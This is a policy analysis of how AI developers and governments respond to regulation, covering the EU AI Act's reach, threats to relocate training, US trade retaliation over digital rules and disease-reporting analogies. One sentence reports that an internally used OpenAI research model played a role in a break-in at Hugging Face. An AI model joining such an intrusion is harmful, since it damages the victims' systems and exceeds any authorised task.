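The recent case that looks most like leverage involves competition law. On 14 September 2026 Apple released Siri AI, a more capable version of its voice assistant, but not on iPhones, iPads or watches in the EU. It was available in Britain but not in China, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

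Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors. According to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*, Apple claims the Commission wants rival assistants to have almost unlimited access to people's devices, including the ability to read messages and make purchases without constant supervision. Apple proposed an intermediate layer, the Trusted System Agent, that would give rivals limited access. Apple says the Commission rejected it. The Commission replies that the law does not stop Apple from launching Siri AI and that the decision is Apple's alone.

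According to SMARTmania's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho*, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman claims that Apple is using the missing product to pressure the Commission, hoping frustrated customers will turn against the EU's approach. Heute's *Apple-KI* reports that he considers the end of March 2027 the best case for a European launch.

Apple does offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. The DMA's duty to open up applies to the iPhone and iPad, so Apple is withholding the feature almost exactly where the rule applies, as a company avoiding the cost of compliance would. If Apple wanted only to annoy as many customers as possible, it could have withheld the Mac version too. But Apple has named the concession it wants, and the Commission is most likely to hear complaints from iPhone owners. Apple is probably both avoiding the cost of compliance and pressing the Commission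 for a concession. Gurman's claim about Apple's intentions rests on his own reporting, and Apple says it is still looking for a solution.

No count like GovAI's exists for general-purpose models since the Commission's fining powers began. The researchers thought that American security policy might by then be the greater barrier to European access. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut down some models in June because it could not reliably comply with a US restriction on foreign nationals. A new count would need to separate such cases from responses to the AI Act.

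The AI Act's transition rules offer a way to test whether the Act is delaying releases. General-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). A developer avoiding the Act could therefore keep selling its older models in the EU and hold back new ones. If, after August 2026, new models began to arrive late in the EU but on time in the UK, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that the AI Act was causing the delays.

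For smaller developers, the best source is Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million notes on changes, up to September 2026. Only about 1,500 of these mentioned the AI Act. The description pages that did mostly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility, often to the user, and some claimed that the Act did not apply.

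The researchers added an unplanned category for claims that the Act did not apply after they came across some. They added no such category for developers leaving Europe. This is only weak evidence against a wave of departures, because a developer who stops uploading models leaves no record to search.

A developer of downloadable models can also exclude Europe in the licence while leaving the files publicly available. Tencent did this with its Hunyuan video model, whose licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act alone can't explain that list. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for the European market takes on the duties of a provider if the original developer clearly excludes the EU. The regulator then has to deal with a company that may know little about how the model was trained.

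### What moving a training run involves

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in New York's law, would take about 70 million chip-hours on the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, which performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. With 30,000 of these chips, the run would take about 14 weeks and draw roughly 40 megawatts. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, including perhaps $8 million for electricity. The largest developers now use faster chips and many more of them, but training requires the same inputs.

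Some of what a training run needs is easy to move abroad. Engineers can start and monitor the run from another continent, and a developer can copy its training data over a network, although privacy law may restrict the transfer of personal data. Chips and power are harder to move. If a cloud company has tens of thousands of idle chips in another country, the developer can rent them within weeks. Otherwise, someone has to build a data centre and connect it to the grid, which usually takes more than a year. American export controls also restrict where companies can send the most advanced chips, so a country with cheap electricity and no AI law may still be unable to host the run.

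Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $10 million a year, and moving a training run abroad would delay the finished model by a month. If the model would earn $50 million a month, moving would cost far more than it saves. The calculation changes if the rule might block the model altogether, or if the developer has not yet chosen a site for its next data centre, since choosing Norway over Germany at that stage costs little. A strict rule should therefore affect where companies build long before it makes them move a run they have already planned.

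Moving training abroad helps a company only if the law depends on where training happens. English copyright law does. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, claiming that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model on rented Amazon computers in the United States, and Getty dropped the claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

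Getty also argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy into Britain by making the model available there. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this, because the trained model does not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point, and later got permission to appeal on the import question. Under this judgment, a company can train a model abroad on British photographs and sell it in Britain without infringing copyright through the training or the import. But the case doesn't show that any company moved its training abroad. Stability had ordinary reasons to rent American computers, and nothing in the judgment suggests it chose them to escape British law.

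The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a provider needs a policy for respecting EU copyright law even if it did all its copying in a country where that was legal. The drafters' stated aim was to prevent companies from gaining an advantage by training where copyright standards are lower.

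| What the developer does | English copyright law, after the Getty judgment | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad and sells the model in the jurisdiction | Doesn't reach the training or the import of the model | Applies |
| Trains in the jurisdiction and sells only abroad | Applies to the training | Mostly doesn't apply |
| Trains abroad and uses the model only inside the company | Doesn't reach the training | Disputed |

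A developer can escape a rule like the EU's only by giving up European customers. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU should discourage developers from leaving both by keeping compliance cheap and by relying on its 450 million consumers. If a developer can reuse its test results and documents for regulators elsewhere, meeting the EU's requirements adds little to its costs. Lower costs would not, however, ease a company's fear of what the documents might reveal.

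### Models that never leave the company

The approach works less well for models that developers never sell. Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally, including to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used this way.

Under the EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which a company using its own model in-house doesn't seem to do. But in-house use can still trigger these duties under Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

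The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, the most powerful models remain covered by the rules even if nobody outside the company uses them.

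One good objection is that recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Another is that the Act leaves out models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. The text of recital 97 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also excludes models used solely for research and prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that uses an unreleased model only for AI research could claim either exemption. Pistillo accepts a research exception but reads it as covering only models made and used solely for science.

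In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026) points to this report in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house.

Location could matter again for these models. A company that used an unreleased model only in San Francisco could reasonably argue that it had not put anything into service in the EU. Pistillo considers the argument that the Act also applies where a system's output is used in the EU. That might cover code an internal model wrote for a European product, but a regulator would struggle to trace it. California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

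A developer worried about the AI Act has more to gain from delaying a European launch and using the model internally in the United States, where the European regulator might never learn of it, than from moving its computers.

### The warnings that developers would leave California

In August 2024, California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to adopt a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have let the attorney general sue them over serious harm.

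Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation. If the report was accurate, those paused office talks are the only known sign that a company changed its plans.

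OpenAI supported some regulation. In 2023 it had openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Kwon's letter called for federal rules. His warning was therefore ordinary lobbying over who should regulate, though he used the prospect of departures as an argument.

Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters. He added that the industry had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. His legal point was strong, at least against the claim that companies would move their offices. A developer could have escaped the bill by refusing Californian customers, but would have lost one of the richest markets in the world. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the prediction was never tested.

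A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. No large developer is known to have left California or withdrawn a product from the state because of the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters there. There is also no documented case anywhere of a developer moving a training run to escape a safety rule.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and its fines are trivial for the companies it covers. It had been in force for less than a year by autumn 2026, while data centres take years to plan. A company can't escape the law by moving its computers out of state, so even one that hated the law had no reason to move them. The record does count against the claim that any state safety law will drive the industry out.

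A new data centre in Texas would also be weak evidence that California's SB 53 had driven AI training out of the state. OpenAI trains models at Abilene in Texas and xAI at Memphis in Tennessee, and both sites were under development before SB 53 existed. Developers wanted power and land quickly, and industrial electricity is expensive in California, so they already had reasons to build elsewhere.

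### Lessons from pollution rules and factories

Economists have spent decades studying the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to places with weak ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that governments that move first on strict rules can cause statistically significant short-run losses of trade, jobs and plants, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses are small compared with general trends in production.

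Studies of trade have estimated the effects of energy prices and pollution rules. Sato and Dechezleprêtre (2015) found that a 10 per cent increase in the difference between two countries' industrial energy prices raised imports by only about 0.2 per cent. Levinson and Taylor (2008) examined 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986 and attributed about 10 per cent of the average industry's growth in trade with Canada and Mexico to the cost of pollution rules.

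Effects on investment can be larger. Hanna (2010) found that stricter federal air pollution law led the American multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent, but heavily regulated firms did not disproportionately choose developing countries. Becker and Henderson (2000) compared American counties with and without strict air quality rules and found that the rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 per cent.

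The last result is much larger partly because a company that opens a plant in the next county keeps the same customers, suppliers and national laws. It also measures decisions about new plants, and a firm that hasn't built yet can easily choose another site. Both points apply to AI data centres. If American states regulated the act of training, a developer could put its next site across the state line with little trouble, so states have a good reason to base their rules on where a model is sold or who developed it.

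Early studies of pollution rules often found no effect, partly because they compared places at a single moment. Places with many polluting factories tend to adopt strict rules, and some have advantages that keep factories there despite the rules. Later researchers followed the same industries over time and found the small effects described above. As with the early studies, the fact that most of the leading AI companies are still in California does not show that the state can regulate them without driving any away. Its universities, investors and skilled workers may keep companies there despite rules that would drive them out of a less attractive state.

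AI could be more mobile than manufacturing. Cement is expensive to ship, which protects a cement works from foreign competitors, but a trained model can be sent across a border at almost no cost. A developer can also rent chips abroad without building anything. Average effects are not very informative when there are so few frontier developers. If a single company left, that would change what a regulator could see far more than a 5 per cent shift across an industry.

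The form of the rules, however, gives AI developers less reason to move than factories have. A factory that moves escapes limits on local air pollution and can keep selling to the same customers, but a developer that moves its training remains subject to the AI Act as long as it sells in the EU. The environmental estimates are therefore most useful for rules that depend on where training takes place, or for models that a company keeps to itself. They are of little use for predicting whether a developer would give up a large market, because the factories in these studies seldom had to.

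## Governments that retaliate against foreign technology rules

A company's home government can also respond to a foreign rule on the company's behalf. If it puts a tariff on cars from the country that made the rule, it hurts that country's exporters but doesn't reduce the information its regulator receives. If it suspends talks, leaves a technology agreement or ends joint tests of models, the regulator may learn less, as it does when a company itself withdraws cooperation.

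Nearly all the documented disputes are about online platforms, competition and tax. They show how governments react to foreign technology rules in general, and are only indirect evidence about AI safety rules.

### How a Section 301 investigation works

The US government's main tool in these disputes is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows the US Trade Representative (USTR), currently Jamieson Greer, to respond to foreign practices that burden American commerce, including services.

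The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes how the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) investigates foreign trade practices. A company or other interested party can petition USTR, which has 45 days to decide whether to open an investigation, or USTR can open one itself. When it opens an investigation, USTR must publish a notice in the Federal Register, ask the foreign government for consultations and let the public comment. USTR has to act if it finds that the practice violates a trade agreement, but can choose whether to act if the practice is merely "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce.

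USTR can impose tariffs, suspend trade concessions or accept a binding agreement in which the foreign government ends the practice or provides compensation. When no trade agreement is involved, USTR must decide within 12 months. A tariff ends after four years unless someone asks USTR to continue it and USTR reviews the case.

USTR opened an investigation of Brazil on Trump's instructions on 15 July 2025 and finalised a 25 per cent tariff on 15 July 2026, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026). The complaints covered Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments, but also ethanol, corruption and deforestation, so it is impossible to say how much of the tariff was a response to digital rules. The case still shows that an investigation partly about digital rules can lead to a tariff.

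USTR can also move much faster. It took 82 days to find that 60 economies, including the EU, had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour, and the resulting tariffs took effect hours after USTR announced them. The administration was hurrying to replace the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down in February 2026 with new ones on a different legal basis. Because it now uses Section 301 for tariffs of every kind, it is harder for outsiders to tell which complaint each tariff is meant to address.

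Earlier cases on digital services taxes, which governments levy on large technology companies' local revenue, ended without tariffs taking effect. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration investigated such taxes in 11 jurisdictions and found some of them discriminatory. The U.S. Trade Representative announced tariffs in response but immediately suspended them to allow time for talks on a global tax agreement. The agreement stalled, and the United States withdrew from it in 2025.

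### The dispute over Europe's digital rules

On 5 September 2025, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation after the European Commission fined Google $3.5 billion for breaking competition law, as Fortnam (2025) reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*. In December, the Office of the US Trade Representative warned on social media that if the EU kept restricting American service providers, the United States would have to use "every tool at its disposal", including fees or restrictions on foreign services. The warning, quoted in MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025), also applied to other countries that copied the EU's approach.

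USTR named European companies that might suffer from retaliation, including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and Mistral AI, France's leading AI developer, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) adds Siemens and Spotify. All of these companies can complain to the governments that make European law.

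A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to make American platforms censor views they opposed. The bans penalised individuals and did not deprive the Commission of any information, but officials who write future rules may worry about being barred too.

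The United States negotiated while applying pressure. Greer said in April 2026 that his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the law, wanted an investigation only if those talks failed. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Greer was also seeking "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea and Australia.

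On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own search services and for stopping app developers from directing customers to offers outside its store. Two days earlier, American lawmakers had urged Trump to investigate that law and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer responded to the fine the same day, saying that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, 2026, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*).

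This comes close to reverse conditionality, because Greer made serious talks depend on the EU stopping its enforcement. The next day Trump announced an investigation of the EU's practices, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Mason reported in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump promised the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff.

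USTR doesn't appear to have opened that investigation. The Congressional Research Service lists six investigations begun under the second Trump administration up to October 2026, and none concerns the EU's digital rules. On 28 November John Czwartacki, an official in Trump's first administration, was still urging the government to open the investigation formally, writing in the conservative opinion site Townhall. If USTR had started on 24 July and worked as fast as it did on forced labour, it could have reached a finding by mid-October.

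On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies because it considers that their governments support too much manufacturing capacity. These tariffs are separate from the ones Trump promised. USTR's findings on the EU concern cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, according to The National Law Review (2026). The proposed rate for European goods is up to 15 per cent, including existing duties, which matches the limit in the 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

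The US government could still use those tariffs as leverage in the digital dispute. USTR also proposed an alternative rate of 20 per cent for the EU, to be used if consultations or the EU's existing commitments prove unsatisfactory. In the 2025 deal the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", so the US government could claim that another fine breaks that promise. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Even if half of those goods were exempt, an extra five percentage points of tariff on the rest would come to about €13 billion a year, many times the Google fine.

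If dialogue ever ended as threatened, it had resumed by 30 November, when Greer joined European trade ministers by video to discuss transatlantic cooperation, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). The Commission had also imposed its July fine despite the previous year's warnings. American pressure may have reduced that fine, since the law allows up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the amount alone can't show this.

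The US government may be holding off on the investigation because it can't use the threat in negotiations once it has carried it out. It may also not want to endanger the 2025 deal, or USTR's staff may be busy with dozens of other countries. After more than a year of warnings, European officials have reason to doubt that the next fine will lead to an investigation. But given what happened to Brazil, they have more reason to expect a tariff if the United States does open one.

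The AI part of this dispute is mainly about competition. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should give rival AI assistants the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Greer called two of the Commission's recent actions against Google, on Android and on search, a "de facto forced technology transfer", and neither action concerns the safety of AI models.

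### Canada's tax and Britain's technology deal

Canada abandoned its digital services tax after the United States broke off trade talks. The tax took 3 per cent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the first payments, covering several years, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump ended all trade negotiations with Canada because of the tax. Two days later, the Canadian government halted the payments and announced that it would repeal the tax, and the two countries resumed talks.

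This is the clearest case of an American threat changing a foreign technology rule, because the interval was short and Trump's demand was explicit. It fits the earlier model of leverage, since suspending talks did little harm to the United States, which buys about three-quarters of Canada's exports. The tax was worth much less to Canada than those exports. Its parliamentary budget officer had estimated that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

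But Canada's concession only restarted the talks. Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent in August, and in October he ended negotiations again, this time over an advertisement that Ontario had paid for. A government deciding whether to drop an AI rule would want to know how long any benefit would last.

Britain faced similar pressure and kept its digital services tax. In September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The deal was meant to bring the two governments' AI institutes closer together. In December the US government reportedly paused the deal because it was dissatisfied with wider trade talks, in which it objected to the tax and to Britain's food standards. Trump was still threatening tariffs over the tax in April 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026).

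The reported pause is the closest any of these disputes has come to AI safety. A dispute over tax and food put cooperation between two AI institutes at risk, at least formally. The British institute could still get access to the most sensitive American models, since it was testing Anthropic's Mythos by April 2026. But Anthropic gave it that access, so this is little evidence of what the two governments were sharing with each other.

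Threats have not stopped European governments from proposing new taxes. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that planned digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. By November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, was proposing an EU-wide digital services tax. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support national taxes, while Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant about an EU tax. An EU tax needs unanimous approval, so the proposal may fail even if the American threat has no effect.

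Threats probably have more effect than these cases show. If a finance minister quietly drops a planned tax because of what happened to Canada, outsiders will see neither the tax nor any retaliation. The same could happen to an AI safety bill before anyone publishes a draft.

### Whether pressure delayed the AI Act

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through a law known as the Omnibus. American officials had by then criticised European regulation for more than a year. Comparing what each side wanted with what the EU changed is one way to check whether their criticism caused the delay.

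In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In August Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips to countries with digital taxes or digital regulation. AI developers need these exports, but he was complaining about taxes and platform laws.

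In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. They said the rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank who had written an influential report on the EU's economy, called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

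| EU rules | US government's position | European companies' request in July 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Objected to the draft Code of Practice | Two-year pause | Began on time in August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Not a main complaint | Two-year pause | Postponed by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and 12 months for regulated products such as medical devices |
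| Digital Markets Act and DSA | Demanded changes and threatened tariffs | Not part of the request | Still in force; the Commission continued to impose fines |

The EU gave European companies much of what they wanted but gave the US government little. High-risk duties apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the duties for general-purpose models apply to a small number of developers, and most of the largest are American. If the Commission had wanted to satisfy the US government, it would more likely have postponed the duties for those developers.

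The Commission gave a practical reason for the postponement. Companies can show that a high-risk system meets the law by following technical standards, which cover, for instance, how to test the system's accuracy. The European bodies writing these standards had missed their 2025 deadline, and several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, a hospital supplier would have had to decide how much testing was enough, and might have had to test again once the standards appeared.

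The late standards were a genuine reason for the delay, but they don't fully explain its timing. The Commission knew in July 2025 that the standards were late, yet a spokesman insisted there would be no pause. By the time it proposed one in November, the standards had fallen further behind, European industry had continued to lobby and the EU had signed its trade deal with the United States. The late standards made a delay easy to defend, but pressure from European companies probably influenced the Commission's decision more than American pressure did.

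American officials didn't treat the proposal as a concession either. Five days after the Commission published it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The proposal would also have given the AI Office more power over AI products built by the developers of the underlying models, which a government defending those developers would not have requested. The US government is also not known to have withdrawn safety cooperation to obtain the delay.

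### Cooperation on AI safety

The United States became less willing to join international statements on AI. It signed the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but in February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, which about 60 other countries supported, including China and India. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance criticised European rules and warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

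The change of government explains the American refusal to sign the declaration better than the foreign rules discussed in Vance's speech. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and had already revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. The declaration was also not binding and threatened no company. Britain refused to sign too, objecting that the text offered too little clarity on global governance and paid too little attention to national security risks.

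Cooperation between technical experts is more useful. In 2024 the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and six other members founded a network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes' staff have tested models together, partly to learn why different teams get different results from the same system. A regulator with a small evaluation unit gains a lot because other members can show it which methods work.

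In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the additional job of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Like the companies themselves, CAISI therefore has a reason to be careful about what it tells regulators. If it found a serious flaw in an American model, telling the EU's AI Office could help the European Commission build a case against the developer.

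The institutes' work has nevertheless continued in some form. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the American and British institutes had found in their systems. That December, the institutes' international network removed the word "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, but it did not break up. There is no public record of a government suspending joint testing because another government proposed or enforced an AI safety rule.

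A quiet reduction would leave few traces, though. The best way to detect one is to compare how CAISI treats the EU and Britain, which are both members of the network. If CAISI began sharing less with the EU after the Commission's fining powers started, but as much as before with Britain, the AI Act would be one likely cause. Another would be the trust between American and British intelligence agencies, which already share secrets with each other that they don't share with EU institutions.

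Relations between the United States and China are a hard test of whether safety cooperation can survive a trade conflict. American tariffs on Chinese goods under one Section 301 case range from 7.5 to 100 per cent, according to Covington, and tariffs on Chinese semiconductors are due in June 2027. Yet Axios reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US government called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

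The agreement is evidence that governments in a trade dispute may still be willing to discuss AI risks. Both have reason to want warning of an accident, whatever the tariffs are. But the dialogue came out of a summit that also dealt with trade, so either side may regard it as part of a wider bargain and suspend it if the rest fails. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of an unrelated dispute over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

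### The American order of June 2026

The largest loss of access to AI models in 2026 came from a security measure. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, and the order led the company to shut some models down.

Such an order is hard to follow because a company can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but not the customer's nationality. A German engineer in Chicago looks the same as her American colleague. American export law has long treated the release of sensitive technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A laboratory that knows its staff can follow this rule, but a developer that sells access online would have to check the citizenship of every user.

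The order was not reverse conditionality, because it restricted foreigners in general, including those whose governments had no AI law, and the US government did not offer to lift it in return for changes to the AI Act. The administration had already opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments, and the model's hacking abilities are a plausible security reason for that. Later events also fit a security explanation. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, only weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act. The US government would probably not have allowed this if it were using access as leverage against the law.

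Trump's August 2025 threat to restrict technology exports is a reason for some caution, because it shows he had considered using such controls against digital rules. A government can also put a security order to a second purpose after it takes effect. If the US government offered to restore access in exchange for a weaker European rule, the order would become reverse conditionality.

The order showed how much European regulators depend on a decision they can't influence. If American law forbids a provider to give the Commission access to a model, a fine would punish the provider without getting the Commission that access. The Commission could instead restrict the model in the EU, which would protect Europeans from it, but the Commission's experts still couldn't examine it.

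Besides negotiating for access and building its own test environments, the Commission is trying to reduce the EU's reliance on American technology. Townhall complains about billions of euros in public money for European AI infrastructure and about a new "Tech Sovereignty Package" to support European providers. The order did not cause the package, parts of which the EU had planned before June, but it gave supporters a much better argument for it. More European computing power would help the AI Office run its own tests, though the office would still need a developer, and sometimes the US government, to give it access to the model.

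## What states did in other fields: disease, nuclear inspections, aviation, audits and migration

No government has openly stopped joint AI tests because of another government's safety rule. In older fields, governments have hidden disease outbreaks, restricted nuclear inspectors and forbidden their airlines to obey foreign law. But in at least one case, a regulator gained access because of a threat, after seeking it for more than a decade.

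### Reporting disease outbreaks

A country that reports an outbreak can quickly lose trade and tourism. Its trading partners may impose restrictions to keep the disease out, which can be very costly for the country (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise other countries to keep their borders open, but it can't make them do so. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, 47 countries restricted trade or travel against its advice. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) argues that their leaders wanted to protect themselves politically at home. A country with an outbreak therefore can't rely on other countries' promises not to impose restrictions, which *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) identifies as a reason to conceal outbreaks.

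A late report may also mean that a country has too few laboratories. *Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) examined how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that both unwillingness and inability contributed to delays. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* surveyed 56 field epidemiologists. Thirty-six per cent said that fear of economic damage had a high impact on reporting, and another 43 per cent said it had some impact. But almost the same shares blamed poor coordination between agencies, so fear is only one of several common obstacles.

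African governments' incentives to report meningitis changed over time. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims. The vaccine cost $55, more than many could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries with meningitis. A government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. After another large outbreak in 1996, the WHO helped set up a scheme that gave countries subsidised vaccine if they could show that their weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

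Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each change. Relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5 per cent of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year under the Saudi rule, and an additional 6.2 per cent started reporting it each year under the vaccine scheme. Measles reports showed no similar changes.

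Reporting fell most in countries outside the "meningitis belt", the part of Africa with a long history of outbreaks. These countries could more plausibly claim to have no cases than those inside the belt, so the pattern suggests concealment. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise. The number of countries reporting peaked in 1987, an outbreak year, so some decline was likely anyway. The fall is also only marginally significant after subtracting the trend in measles reporting. The WHO standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that their data can't prove causation.

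### When silence stopped working

Until the WHO's members reformed its rules, the organisation could not publish information about an outbreak without the affected country's consent. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes the effect of this rule during the SARS epidemic. On 27 November 2002 the WHO received an early alert about a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, but the Chinese government dismissed its request for details. After a second request in February, the government confirmed an outbreak but insisted it was under control. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March 2003, three and a half months after it received the early alert.

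The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, lets the WHO publish information from other sources if a government doesn't cooperate. Ge models how this changes a government's decision whether to cooperate. Other countries can respond to an outbreak with help or with travel restrictions. Those with close ties to the affected country send more help, and they restrict travel less because the disruption would hurt them too.

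This example applies Ge's formulas to invented values. Suppose a country loses 100 from an outbreak that nobody outside knows about. A well-connected country that reports the outbreak receives help worth 45 and loses 10 to restrictions, which brings its total loss down to 65, so it reports. An isolated country would receive help worth only 30 and lose 40 to restrictions. Reporting would raise its total loss to 110, so it keeps quiet. Once the WHO is able and willing to publish without permission, the isolated country loses 110 if it reports and slightly more if it is caught hiding the outbreak, so it reports too.

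Ge counted WHO outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and measured each country's isolation by how differently it voted from the United States at the United Nations. After 2005, notices increased more for countries that voted less like the United States. Voting differently from China or Russia had no similar effect.

The size of the increase is uncertain. For each additional unit of distance on the voting scale, Ge's estimates imply an increase of between 8 and 38 per cent in the number of notices plus one, depending on how the analysis accounts for each country's own trend. The WHO could also have published more notices after the reform without any change in governments' behaviour. Ge checked this by removing notices that showed no sign of government cooperation, and the result held.

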